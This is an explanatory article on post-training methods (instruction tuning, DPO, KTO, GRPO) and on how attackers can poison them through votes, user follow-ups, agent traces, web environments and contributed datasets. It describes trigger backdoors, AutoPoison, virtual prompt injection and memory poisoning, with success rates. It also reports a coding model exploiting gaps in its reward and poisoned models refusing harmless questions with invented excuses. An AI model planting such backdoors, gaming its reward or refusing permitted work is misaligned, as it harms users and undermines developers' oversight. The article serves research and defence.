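# Attacks on Instruction Tuning and Preference Tuning Through Users, Feedback and Environments

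## How language models are tuned after pretraining

Instruction tuning and preference tuning are the training stages that turn a language model trained on raw text into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Developers get much of the data for these stages from outside sources, such as users' prompts, votes on answers, web pages and tools that automated agents used, and tasks that a program scores. Someone who controls a small part of this data can change what the model learns by planting or altering examples. The effect of a planted example depends on how the training method uses it.

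A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until those probabilities fit a huge body of text. The adaptation stage is all later training that shapes how the model behaves.

### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter version that was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on about 150 billion more in two follow-up stages. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the continuation may well be another question. The adaptation stage that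 follows is short by comparison, taking about nine of the 56 days of training for the larger 32-billion-parameter version.

Instruction tuning comes first. Each example is a prompt *x* with a reference response *y*, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that response. Researchers call the model seen this way a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response. The quantity to maximise is a sum over the tokens of the response:

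$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.09. An update raises all three probabilities and pushes hardest on the token at 0.2, because the push on a token's score is one minus its current probability. The formula doesn't measure whether the response is true, safe or useful, so any response in the data counts as right.

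In 2022, people wrote most instruction-tuning data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example responses by hand for a set of some 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons in writing before it answers, was trained on about 2.27 million examples. Most of the responses came from larger models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are called teacher models when used this way. For one large set of coding problems, the team drew up to 16 solutions per problem from the teacher and kept those that passed automatic tests generated by GPT-4.1. Another 83,054 prompts were written by ordinary users and taken from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, and the teacher generated the answers for Olmo 3 Think to imitate.

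### Learning from preferences

Preference tuning adds something that imitation lacks, a judgement that one response is better than another. The classic route runs through a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a second model to give each response a score *r*, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will prefer:

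$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points means 88%. (The annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so honest preference data already contain plenty of contradictory labels.)

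Reinforcement learning follows. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. But the reward model is an approximation, trustworthy only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that optimises it freely will drift into text where the scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model:

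$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, the reward for that response falls by 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale them so that they sum to one. Read in the other direction, the same equation assigns an implied reward to every response under any policy,

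$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting the implied rewards into the preference formula, with *y_w* for the preferred response and *y_l* for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss and its gradient:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

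$$\nabla\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor weights this update, and is close to 1 when the implied rewards strongly favor the rejected response and close to 0 when they strongly favor the preferred one.

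To see the size of the effect in a toy case, suppose a prompt has one preferred answer, one rejected answer and some other answers. Each answer has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. β and the learning rate are both 1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The first step therefore adds 0.5 to the preferred answer's score and subtracts 0.5 from the rejected answer's score.

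| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 20.0% | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Rejected answer | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| All other answers | 50.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| Weight on the next update | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In a real network, all answers to all prompts share the same weights, so training on one pair also changes the answers to other prompts. This is how tuning generalises, and also how a false label can affect questions that nobody voted on. The preferred answer can also become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards. If the preferred answer had fallen from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 30% to 5%, the loss would be 0.29, lower than after the first step in the table, and 85% of the probability would now be on answers outside the comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras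 (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list this kind of shift to unintended outputs, called "likelihood displacement", among the known mechanisms of DPO.

Pairs are a nuisance to collect. A thumbs-up button produces a verdict on a single response, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) works with exactly that. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the log-ratio between policy and reference model with a reference point *z₀*, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. With default settings the loss for a response marked good is

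$$1-\sigma\Big(\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\Big)\Big)$$

and for a response marked bad the sign inside σ flips. Because σ flattens out at both ends, an example that sits far from the reference point in either direction hardly moves the model. With β at 1, the slope is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.018 at a distance of four, about fourteen times less. DPO behaves differently here: its weight is near its maximum when a label contradicts a strongly held ranking. Ethayarajh and colleagues count KTO's flattening as an advantage with noisy feedback, since a hard-to-learn example may simply carry the wrong label, though they concede that the method can also ignore difficult examples that matter. It is no filter at the start of training, however, when every example sits at the reference point and a false label enters with full force.

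KTO is the natural fit for votes from live use. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes providers as periodically feeding these votes back into training. Users can only vote on responses that the model had some probability of producing.

Preference data can also be built without anyone comparing the responses. The developers of Olmo 3 Think made 200,000 pairs using a fixed rule that took the preferred response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very weak model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. Further instruction tuning on the strong model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but preference tuning on the same kind of responses paired with bad ones made it better, so the improvement came from the contrast between them.

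### Rewards from a program

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier training recipe from the same institute, introduced training on such checks as a final stage after preference tuning, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with a stored one and returning 1 or 0, and checks code by running it against test cases. For instruction following, small programs test whether a response meets constraints such as a required format. For open-ended chat, which no program can check, another language model judges the response.

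The usual algorithm is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, the checker scores each of them, and every answer receives an advantage, its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a model gives four answers to one mathematics problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the other three. The update does not depend on why the first answer scored 1, so if that answer reached the right number through bad reasoning, or used a trick to get past a weak checker,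 the update also reinforces the bad reasoning or the trick.

With two correct answers out of four, the advantages would be +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division in Olmo 3 for that reason. Without it, the one correct answer in the example would have an advantage of 0.75 and the three wrong ones −0.25 each. If all four answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so Olmo 3's training discards such groups. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on, draws its reinforcement-learning test cases only from prompts whose answers had non-zero advantages. Its training runs on Olmo 3 use groups of eight answers, while *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

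GRPO also clips each update. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion since the answer was sampled (27.2% up or 20% down in *WildTrace*), moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. The original version also had a drift penalty. Olmo 3 leaves it out, which its developers say caused no instability, but without it nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point over a long run.

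*DeepSeekMath* puts instruction tuning, DPO and GRPO into a single formula. Each method takes some text, computes the direction in weight space that would make the text more probable, and multiplies it by a coefficient. In instruction tuning, the coefficient is always 1. In DPO, its sign comes from the label and its size depends on how badly the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. In GRPO, the coefficient is the advantage. An outsider can therefore steer the result by influencing the text or whatever sets the coefficient, such as a vote, a label or a scoring program.

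Both instruction tuning and preference tuning can make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models at each stage and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during instruction tuning, which used the output of mainly two teacher models, and little more afterwards. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly and was trained on a broader mix of data, was 38% less diverse than the base model after instruction tuning and lost another 23 percentage points during DPO. The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct was trained from the Think model, whose answers were already less varied, but it suggests that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

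### Agents and traces

An agent is a language model that acts through tools: it opens web pages, runs commands or edits files, reads what comes back and chooses the next action. The record of one run, with its observations and actions in order, is a trace. (Writers on reasoning models also use "trace" for the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. An agent's trace differs in that the environment supplies part of the text.)

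Tuning on traces uses the same mathematics as ordinary instruction tuning. A developer gives a strong teacher model a set of tasks, records its runs and usually keeps the successful ones. Everything up to a given point in the trace serves as the prompt *x*, and the teacher's next action serves as the reference response *y*. A run with twenty actions yields twenty training examples, from which the student model learns to act as the teacher did in the same circumstances. The instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, includes function-calling examples, in which the model invokes an outside tool. This matters for security because strangers may have written the pages that the teacher read, and checking the final outcome does little to catch an odd step in an otherwise successful run.

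### The vocabulary of poisoning

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by planting or altering material in its training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, find that the literature most often assumes an attacker who can add examples to the data but can't change the weights directly.

In a hypothetical example, a company tunes a cooking assistant on 20,000 questions and answers, some of them sent in by the public. One contributor sends in 100 questions that all mention the same small town, each with a sensible answer that ends by recommending the same brand of olive oil. The poison count is 100 and the poison rate is 0.5%. After training, the assistant gives normal advice to nearly everyone, but it recommends the oil when a question mentions the town. This conditional behaviour is a backdoor, and the mention of the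 town is its trigger. A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a language; Li and colleagues treat it as a pattern in the input rather than a fixed string. If the contributor had attached the recommendation to questions of every kind, this would still be poisoning, but there would be no backdoor, and the company would be more likely to notice it.

If the company later expands its data to 200,000 examples and the contributor sends nothing more, the poison count stays at 100 while the poison rate falls to 0.05%. Larger datasets therefore make an attack harder if it needs a certain poison rate, but not if it needs only a certain poison count.

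To measure the damage, a tester asks the assistant 200 new questions that mention the town. If 150 of the answers recommend the oil, the attack success rate is 75%. To interpret this rate, the tester also needs to know how often the assistant recommends the oil when the town is not mentioned, and how often a model tuned on clean data recommends it. The rate also depends on how it is measured. Hillel and colleagues, for example, use the term for both a shift in probability towards the false option in multiple-choice questions and the share of free-text answers that a judge model labels as poisoned.

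## When an interaction changes the model and when it does not

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. A conversation can change them only if a developer later trains on a record of it, or on a signal drawn from it such as a vote. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned memories can do harm without such training, so they need different defences than attacks on tuning do.

### What counts as an attack on tuning

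A model with weights θ gives a response *y* to an input *x* with probability π_θ(y|x). An attacker who manipulates a single conversation changes *x*, while one who attacks tuning changes θ, so the model afterwards answers the same *x* differently.

An attack on tuning through interaction is a deliberate attempt to change θ by someone who cannot write to the weights or the training data. The attacker can act only through the prompts, votes, web pages, tool outputs, files and tasks involved in using the model or collecting data. The attack succeeds if a later training run causes the model to show the behaviour the attacker wanted without the manipulation that first produced it. A backdoor may still need its trigger, but not the instructions that first made the model misbehave.

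Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They count something as a fine-tuning attack only if the bad behaviour comes from an update to the model's parameters, and they exclude attacks that work purely through prompts or retrieved text.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer tried to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a kind of direct prompting attack. The person who writes a jailbreak is normally the one who receives the answer, and other users' conversations are unaffected. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text is in a document or tool output, so the victim is usually someone else, whose agent reads it while doing a task. The injection affects another person only if that person's agent also reads the text.

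Memory poisoning is easier to mistake for training. Many assistants save notes about their users and past tasks, and later put the relevant ones back into the input. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, note that an attacker needs to write to such a store only once, whereas a prompt injection or a jailbreak has to be in the input every time. Their attacks succeeded about half the time on average across the two agent systems they tested. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents and other outside material to make assistants save a false memory about the user, which worked in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with the open model Kimi K2.6. To the user, this may look like a model that has learned something false, but the false note is stored in a database outside the model, and deleting it removes the cause.

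Two other attacks do change the weights, but they require an attacker with much more power. In the first, the attacker tunes a model on data of their choice, either by downloading an open model or by uploading the data to a fine-tuning service and getting back a tuned copy. In the second, the attacker tampers with a dataset directly and writes both the input and the output of a training example. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this direct poisoning with environment poisoning. In direct poisoning, the attacker poses as a data supplier and provides finished traces that already pair a trigger with a harmful action. In environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a web page or a tool, and the developer's own teacher model has to read the planted text and carry out the action.

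| Attack | What the attacker controls | Do the weights change? | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The prompt in their own conversation | No | Usually only that conversation | Until the conversation ends |
| Prompt injection | Text in a page, file or tool output | No | Users whose agents read the text | While the text is in the input |
| Memory poisoning | Text that an agent saves as a memory | No | Whoever relies on that memory store | Until someone deletes the entry |
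| Fine-tuning by the model's owner | The data and the training of one copy | Yes | Users of that copy | As long as people use the copy |
| Direct tampering with a dataset | Finished examples, including the responses | Yes | Potentially all users of the tuned model | Until further training removes it |
| Attack on tuning through interaction | Only prompts, votes, pages, tools or tasks | Yes, if the attack succeeds | Potentially all users of the tuned model | Until further training removes it |

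To find out where a strange behaviour comes from, a tester can open a new conversation from a different account, with an empty memory and none of the suspicious text. If the behaviour persists, and an earlier version of the model doesn't show it, the most likely explanation is a change in the weights.

### Four conditions for a lasting change

For an interaction to leave a lasting mark on the model, four things have to happen:

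1. The attacker's content reaches a model whose behaviour the developer records.
2. That model produces the behaviour the attacker wants.
3. The record survives the developer's selection of training data.
4. Training reinforces the behaviour.

Take the cooking assistant again, and suppose that the contributor who wanted it to recommend a brand of olive oil can no longer send in examples. They can only chat with the assistant and press the thumbs-up button. They ask 1,000 questions that mention the town, worded so that the brand is one natural answer among several. The assistant names it in 300 replies, and they upvote those. If the company trains on a random fifth of its votes, the expected number of poisoned records is

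$$N\times p_{\text{reach}}\times p_{\text{produce}}\times p_{\text{select}}=1{,}000\times 1\times 0.3\times 0.2=60$$

Each of the 60 poisoned records then contributes to the weight update with a coefficient that depends on the training method. If any of the three probabilities is zero, there are no poisoned records, and if the coefficient is zero, the records have no effect.

A chatbot user meets the first condition automatically, because the model reads whatever they type. For someone who plants text on a website, this condition can be the main obstacle, since the teacher model may never load the page.

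The second is harder for the user. In Hillel and colleagues' threat model, the user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the response always comes from the model. If the cooking assistant never names the brand, the user has no response naming it to upvote. A teacher model that reads planted instructions and ignores them also stops the attack. Its trace then shows the attacker's text followed by the correct action, which can teach the student to ignore such instructions too. Boisvert and colleagues add that the harmful action has to be one the agent's software accepts, because an invalid command only produces an error, and training on it would at best teach the student to issue commands that don't work.

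The third condition matters because developers often discard most of what they record. WildFeedback, a public dataset of conversations, keeps roughly 3% of the WildChat collection, selected for signs of implicit feedback such as complaints and requests for a correction or revision. A poisoned conversation without any of these signs would probably be dropped. But an attacker who knows the rule can write a complaint as easily as anyone else, so a filter of this kind favors informative conversations but does little to exclude dishonest ones.

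The fourth condition depends most on the algorithm. Ordinary instruction tuning reinforces every response in the dataset, so a poisoned trace meets the condition once it gets through the filter. The condition is harder to meet when the attacker relies on votes. Hillel and colleagues list three properties of a useful poisoned record. The prompt should resemble the questions that the attacker wants to influence, or the change won't carry over to them. The model should produce the false answer with a reasonable probability, but not every time, because training can't make a response more likely if it is already certain. A prompt that forces the answer therefore meets the second condition but fails the fourth. The conflict is weaker when one model's traces train another, since the teacher can always take an action that the student would rarely take.

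### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot, gets the forbidden answer and leaves, and a month later the provider trains on the conversation. If the training happens to reinforce the answer, the jailbreak has also changed the model, and the effect on other users is the same as if somebody had planned it. Under the definition, it still isn't an attack on tuning unless the user meant to influence the training, for instance by upvoting the answer for that purpose. Environment poisoning has the same two stages, but the attacker intends to influence training from the start. It begins as a prompt injection against the teacher model and becomes poisoning when the student trains on the resulting trace. Boisvert and colleagues see this persistence through training as the key difference from a one-off injection.

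A saved memory that never affects the weights falls outside the definition, even if it lasts for years. The hardest cases to classify are agents that write instructions for themselves. Dash and colleagues describe a system in which the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, then revises the procedure each time it runs without an error. If an attacker slips a harmful step into the first version, later revisions build around that step and can make it harder to remove. The agent is learning in the everyday sense, but the procedure is a text file and the weights don't change. This could become an attack on tuning if the developer later trains on the agent's traces, because the poisoned procedure would shape the actions in them.

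A user may also give a false vote by mistake, by pressing the wrong button or believing a wrong answer. This counts as misleading feedback, not an attack, but the training algorithm treats it the same as a malicious vote because neither the KTO nor the DPO loss contains a term for intention. The distinction matters for defence because a company that looks for suspicious accounts will miss honest people who are wrong, while a limit on how far any one account can move the model helps against both mistakes and attacks. Random slips tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction. A popular misconception doesn't cancel out either, and thousands of sincere users who share one could do more damage than a single attacker.

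### Deployed systems that learn from use

Attackers have exploited this kind of channel before. NIST gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that users poisoned in less than a day. Another of its examples is Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending millions of emails. Both attacks relied on the system continuing to learn after its release. NIST also says that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. A product that trains on its users' behaviour gives every user a small amount of that control.

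Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs such a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer, its coding model, on live use. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. It then updates all the model's weights, tests that the new version is not significantly worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in one day.

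Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users who let the editor choose the model. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The account includes no sample sizes or margins of error, and Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2.5. Still, the figures suggest that ordinary users' reactions changed the model in ways that other users could notice.

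Jackson and colleagues discuss how Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward, but they don't mention hostile users. An attacker would meet the first condition by using the editor, and could influence the reward by keeping or deleting the model's edits. The model would still have to write the code the attacker wanted, and a single account would contribute very little to each update, because the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches. The short cycle might help the attacker, who could see within hours whether an attempt had worked. The tests before release should catch a general loss of coding ability, but they might miss a backdoor that appears only with a rare trigger.

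According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode, but it may use and store their prompts and code when the mode is off. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A poisoned version would affect fewer people, but each employee's interactions would make up a much larger share of its training data.

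Cursor first used this method on Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, and later on Composer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), written by another team that tried to reproduce the method, reports that Tab learned from whether people accepted or rejected its suggestions and that it received over 400 million requests a day.

Tencent Cloud developers have used a code-completion model that learns from what programmers finally write. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) waited until a programmer had finished with a gap in the code, then used the final text there as the correct answer. Another language model cut the text to a suitable length, and a further check removed unreliable examples. Users accepted 35.7% of the model's suggestions after training, up from 25.7% before.

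Echo also weakens a protection that voting systems have. Voters can only choose among responses the model has written, but a programmer whose finished code becomes the training target writes the response. The second condition then no longer depends on the model, and protection depends mainly on the filter. Dong and colleagues argue that the data are trustworthy because programmers are responsible for the result. That is reasonable for the Tencent Cloud developers whose work they collected, but less so for a service that anyone can join.

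Chatbots can learn from even less than this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on users' heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. They built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so each heart counted for far more than it would have in a random sample. They then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

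The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, but scored 16% lower on the helpfulness reward. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the tuned model began to say goodbye too often, though no one had asked it to. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Through the reward model, the users' habit had changed the model's weights, which affected conversations with people who did not share that habit.

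### Learning from the next message

A developer may not need buttons at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on whatever the user types next. Their method takes the model's response *y* and asks how probable each token would have been if the model had already seen the user's follow-up message *o*. Call this probability *q_i* for the token at position *i*, and call the token's original probability *p_i*. Each token then gets its own coefficient:

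$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the model opened an email with a casual greeting that had a probability of 0.20, and the user replied that the email should be more formal. Given that reply, the model assigns the greeting a probability of 0.05. The coefficient is log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, so training makes the greeting less likely. A word that rose from 0.20 to 0.40 would get +0.69. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the coefficients stay near zero, so the conversation fails the fourth condition and training on it barely changes the model.

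The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7, so the method works even without careful filtering. In a separate test, a simulated user with fixed tastes supplied all the feedback to a smaller model. After 50 interactions, a judge model chose the tuned version's responses over the original's more than 85% of the time. When another simulated user's tastes were reversed after 250 interactions, the model's responses soon changed to match.

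A small model can change this fast when it learns from only one consistent user. A public service would mix that user's feedback with many other people's, and the experiments included no attackers. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction. This is because the user writes both the prompt and the follow-up, and under the formula, a false correction that the model treats as true changes its probabilities just as a true one does. The researchers suggest that a developer could add principles to the prompt that presents the follow-up, to guide how the model interprets it, but they did not test this as a defence.

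### What is known about filtering

Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model, which was trained on hearts from users, sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. They tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, saw only a marginal improvement, and decided against major filtering. They kept the adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter them. That may work against plainly harmful responses, but it is less clear that it would stop a false statement about a company or a preference for one brand. The team also found that the reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

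The large laboratories have published little about how they filter user feedback for their current models. Hillel and colleagues ran their attack on open-weight models and say they could not evaluate the proprietary safeguards in commercial systems. To estimate the risk for a particular chatbot, an outsider would need to know what share of votes and conversations is used in training, whether the provider caps the influence of one account, and how it looks for groups of accounts that vote together.

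## Planted examples in instruction tuning

If a developer trains on a dataset that accepts public contributions, a contributor can write both the prompt and the response, so unlike someone who can only vote on responses, they don't need a model to produce the bad answer first. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cite as examples Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of training tasks whose organisers encouraged anyone to submit, and FLAN, which combines many open datasets. Paid contractors could also plant examples, although researchers have studied that route less.

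Shared chat logs give an attacker less control if the developer replaces the logged answers, as the Olmo 3 team did with WildChat, instead of training on them.

### Why unrelated examples don't cancel the planted ones

In the cooking assistant's dataset, 100 of the 20,000 examples mention a small town and recommend a brand of olive oil. The assistant still learns this association, because the other 19,900 examples contain almost no information about how to answer when the town comes up.

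Wan and colleagues explain this with a much simpler model, a classifier that decides whether a text is positive by adding up one weight for each word or phrase:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid x)=\sigma(s),\qquad s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots$$

Here *x_i* is the number of times phrase *i* appears and *w_i* is its weight. Let *T* be the trigger phrase. For a training example with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

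$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

A text without the trigger has *x_T* = 0, so it doesn't directly change the trigger's weight. A positively labeled text that contains the trigger once raises the weight by the learning rate times 0.5 if the classifier is undecided (*s* = 0), 0.95 if it scores the text as clearly negative (*s* = −3), and 0.05 if it scores the text as clearly positive (*s* = +3). The most effective poison is therefore a text that repeats the trigger and has a positive label, but that the classifier scores as negative.

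Phrases share weights in a language model, so training on unrelated examples changes the weights that a backdoor depends on. Those changes don't consistently work against the backdoor, but the changes from honest examples on the same subject do. If other contributors had sent in 1,000 ordinary questions about the town, the assistant would have been trained on ten answers without the olive oil for every answer with it.

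The model's earlier training can also compete with planted examples, though not reliably. In one experiment below, a fictional brand was easier to plant than a famous one. Yet Wan and colleagues needed only 100 examples to make models treat an openly insulting phrase about an actor as praise.

### Attacks with a trigger

Wan and colleagues tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting toxic language, with about 500 examples in each. They added a total of 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, to five of these datasets. They used a film character's name as the trigger and aimed to make the model classify negative texts containing the name as positive. On 13 tasks outside the training data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name.

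Those poisoned examples had false labels, which a careful reviewer could spot. The team also tried correctly labeled examples, choosing positive texts that a model would predict to be negative. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. This version is weaker but harder to stop, because it would still work if the developer replaced the contributed labels with new ones.

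The model trained for ten passes over the data, so it saw every poisoned example ten times. It learned the poison more slowly than the real tasks. After two passes, the error rate was 21.4%, while accuracy on ordinary texts was already within 4.5% of its final level.

A second experiment aimed to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The poisoned model's typical output was then about two characters long. The attack was much stronger when the poisoned examples came from more tasks. With 756 poisoned examples from two training tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. Taking the same number of examples from 36 tasks increased the loss to between 43 and 46 points.

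Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instructions in the training examples, not the texts or their labels. Suppose a few instructions in a dataset of film reviews have unusual wording, and every review paired with one of them is positive. Each example is correct, but the model can learn that the wording means "positive" and ignore the review. The researchers had ChatGPT write plausible instructions for this purpose and tested them on FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, with four classification datasets.

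Changing the instructions gave an average attack success rate of 95.4%, compared with 46.0% for the best attack that altered the texts instead. Rewriting the texts in a biblical style gave a success rate of 17.3%, but rewriting the instructions in that style gave 88.1%. Xu and colleagues suspect that instructions influence instruction-tuned models more than the text below them does. To use the backdoor, someone has to give the model the planted instruction. Someone trying to get a hateful post past a filter can't do that if the website's operator writes the instruction and the user supplies only the post.

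### Changing behaviour in general or on one topic

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) introduces AutoPoison, a method that uses no trigger. The attacker adds a request to an ordinary prompt, such as to mention a certain brand, and sends both to a capable model. The attacker then pairs the model's response with the original prompt, without the added request. The resulting example contains a fluent answer to the original prompt that also mentions the brand.

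Shu and colleagues replaced 520 to 5,200 responses (1% to 10%) in a 52,000-example dataset and used it to tune OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The tuned models mentioned a fast-food chain in answers about dinner parties and Swedish companies. With a different hidden request, the models learned to refuse harmless questions with a plausible excuse, including questions that were not in the training data.

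A filter for odd-looking text would have had trouble catching these examples. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability. Average perplexity was 3.90 for the clean responses, 4.86 for those with the brand name and 3.68 for the planted refusals, so the refusals looked more normal than the clean responses. Inserting the brand name at random places, a cruder method, raised perplexity to 7.38.

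Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, generated responses in the same way but used only prompts about one topic. The tuned model then answers questions on that topic as if they contained the hidden request. The team tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned to make its answers more negative. They also tested AutoPoison with the same number of poisoned examples on random prompts. The table shows the share of negative answers to 200 new questions on each topic.

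| Topic | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 22% | 32% |

Far fewer poisoned examples were enough for a visible effect. With 26, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40% were. The share hardly rose after that, partly because some questions asked for plain facts or for his achievements. The attack that made the model add an irrelevant line to Python programs started to work only at around 260 examples and reached a 39.6% success rate with 520. Even with the same model and dataset, an attacker can need about ten times as many examples for one behaviour as for another.

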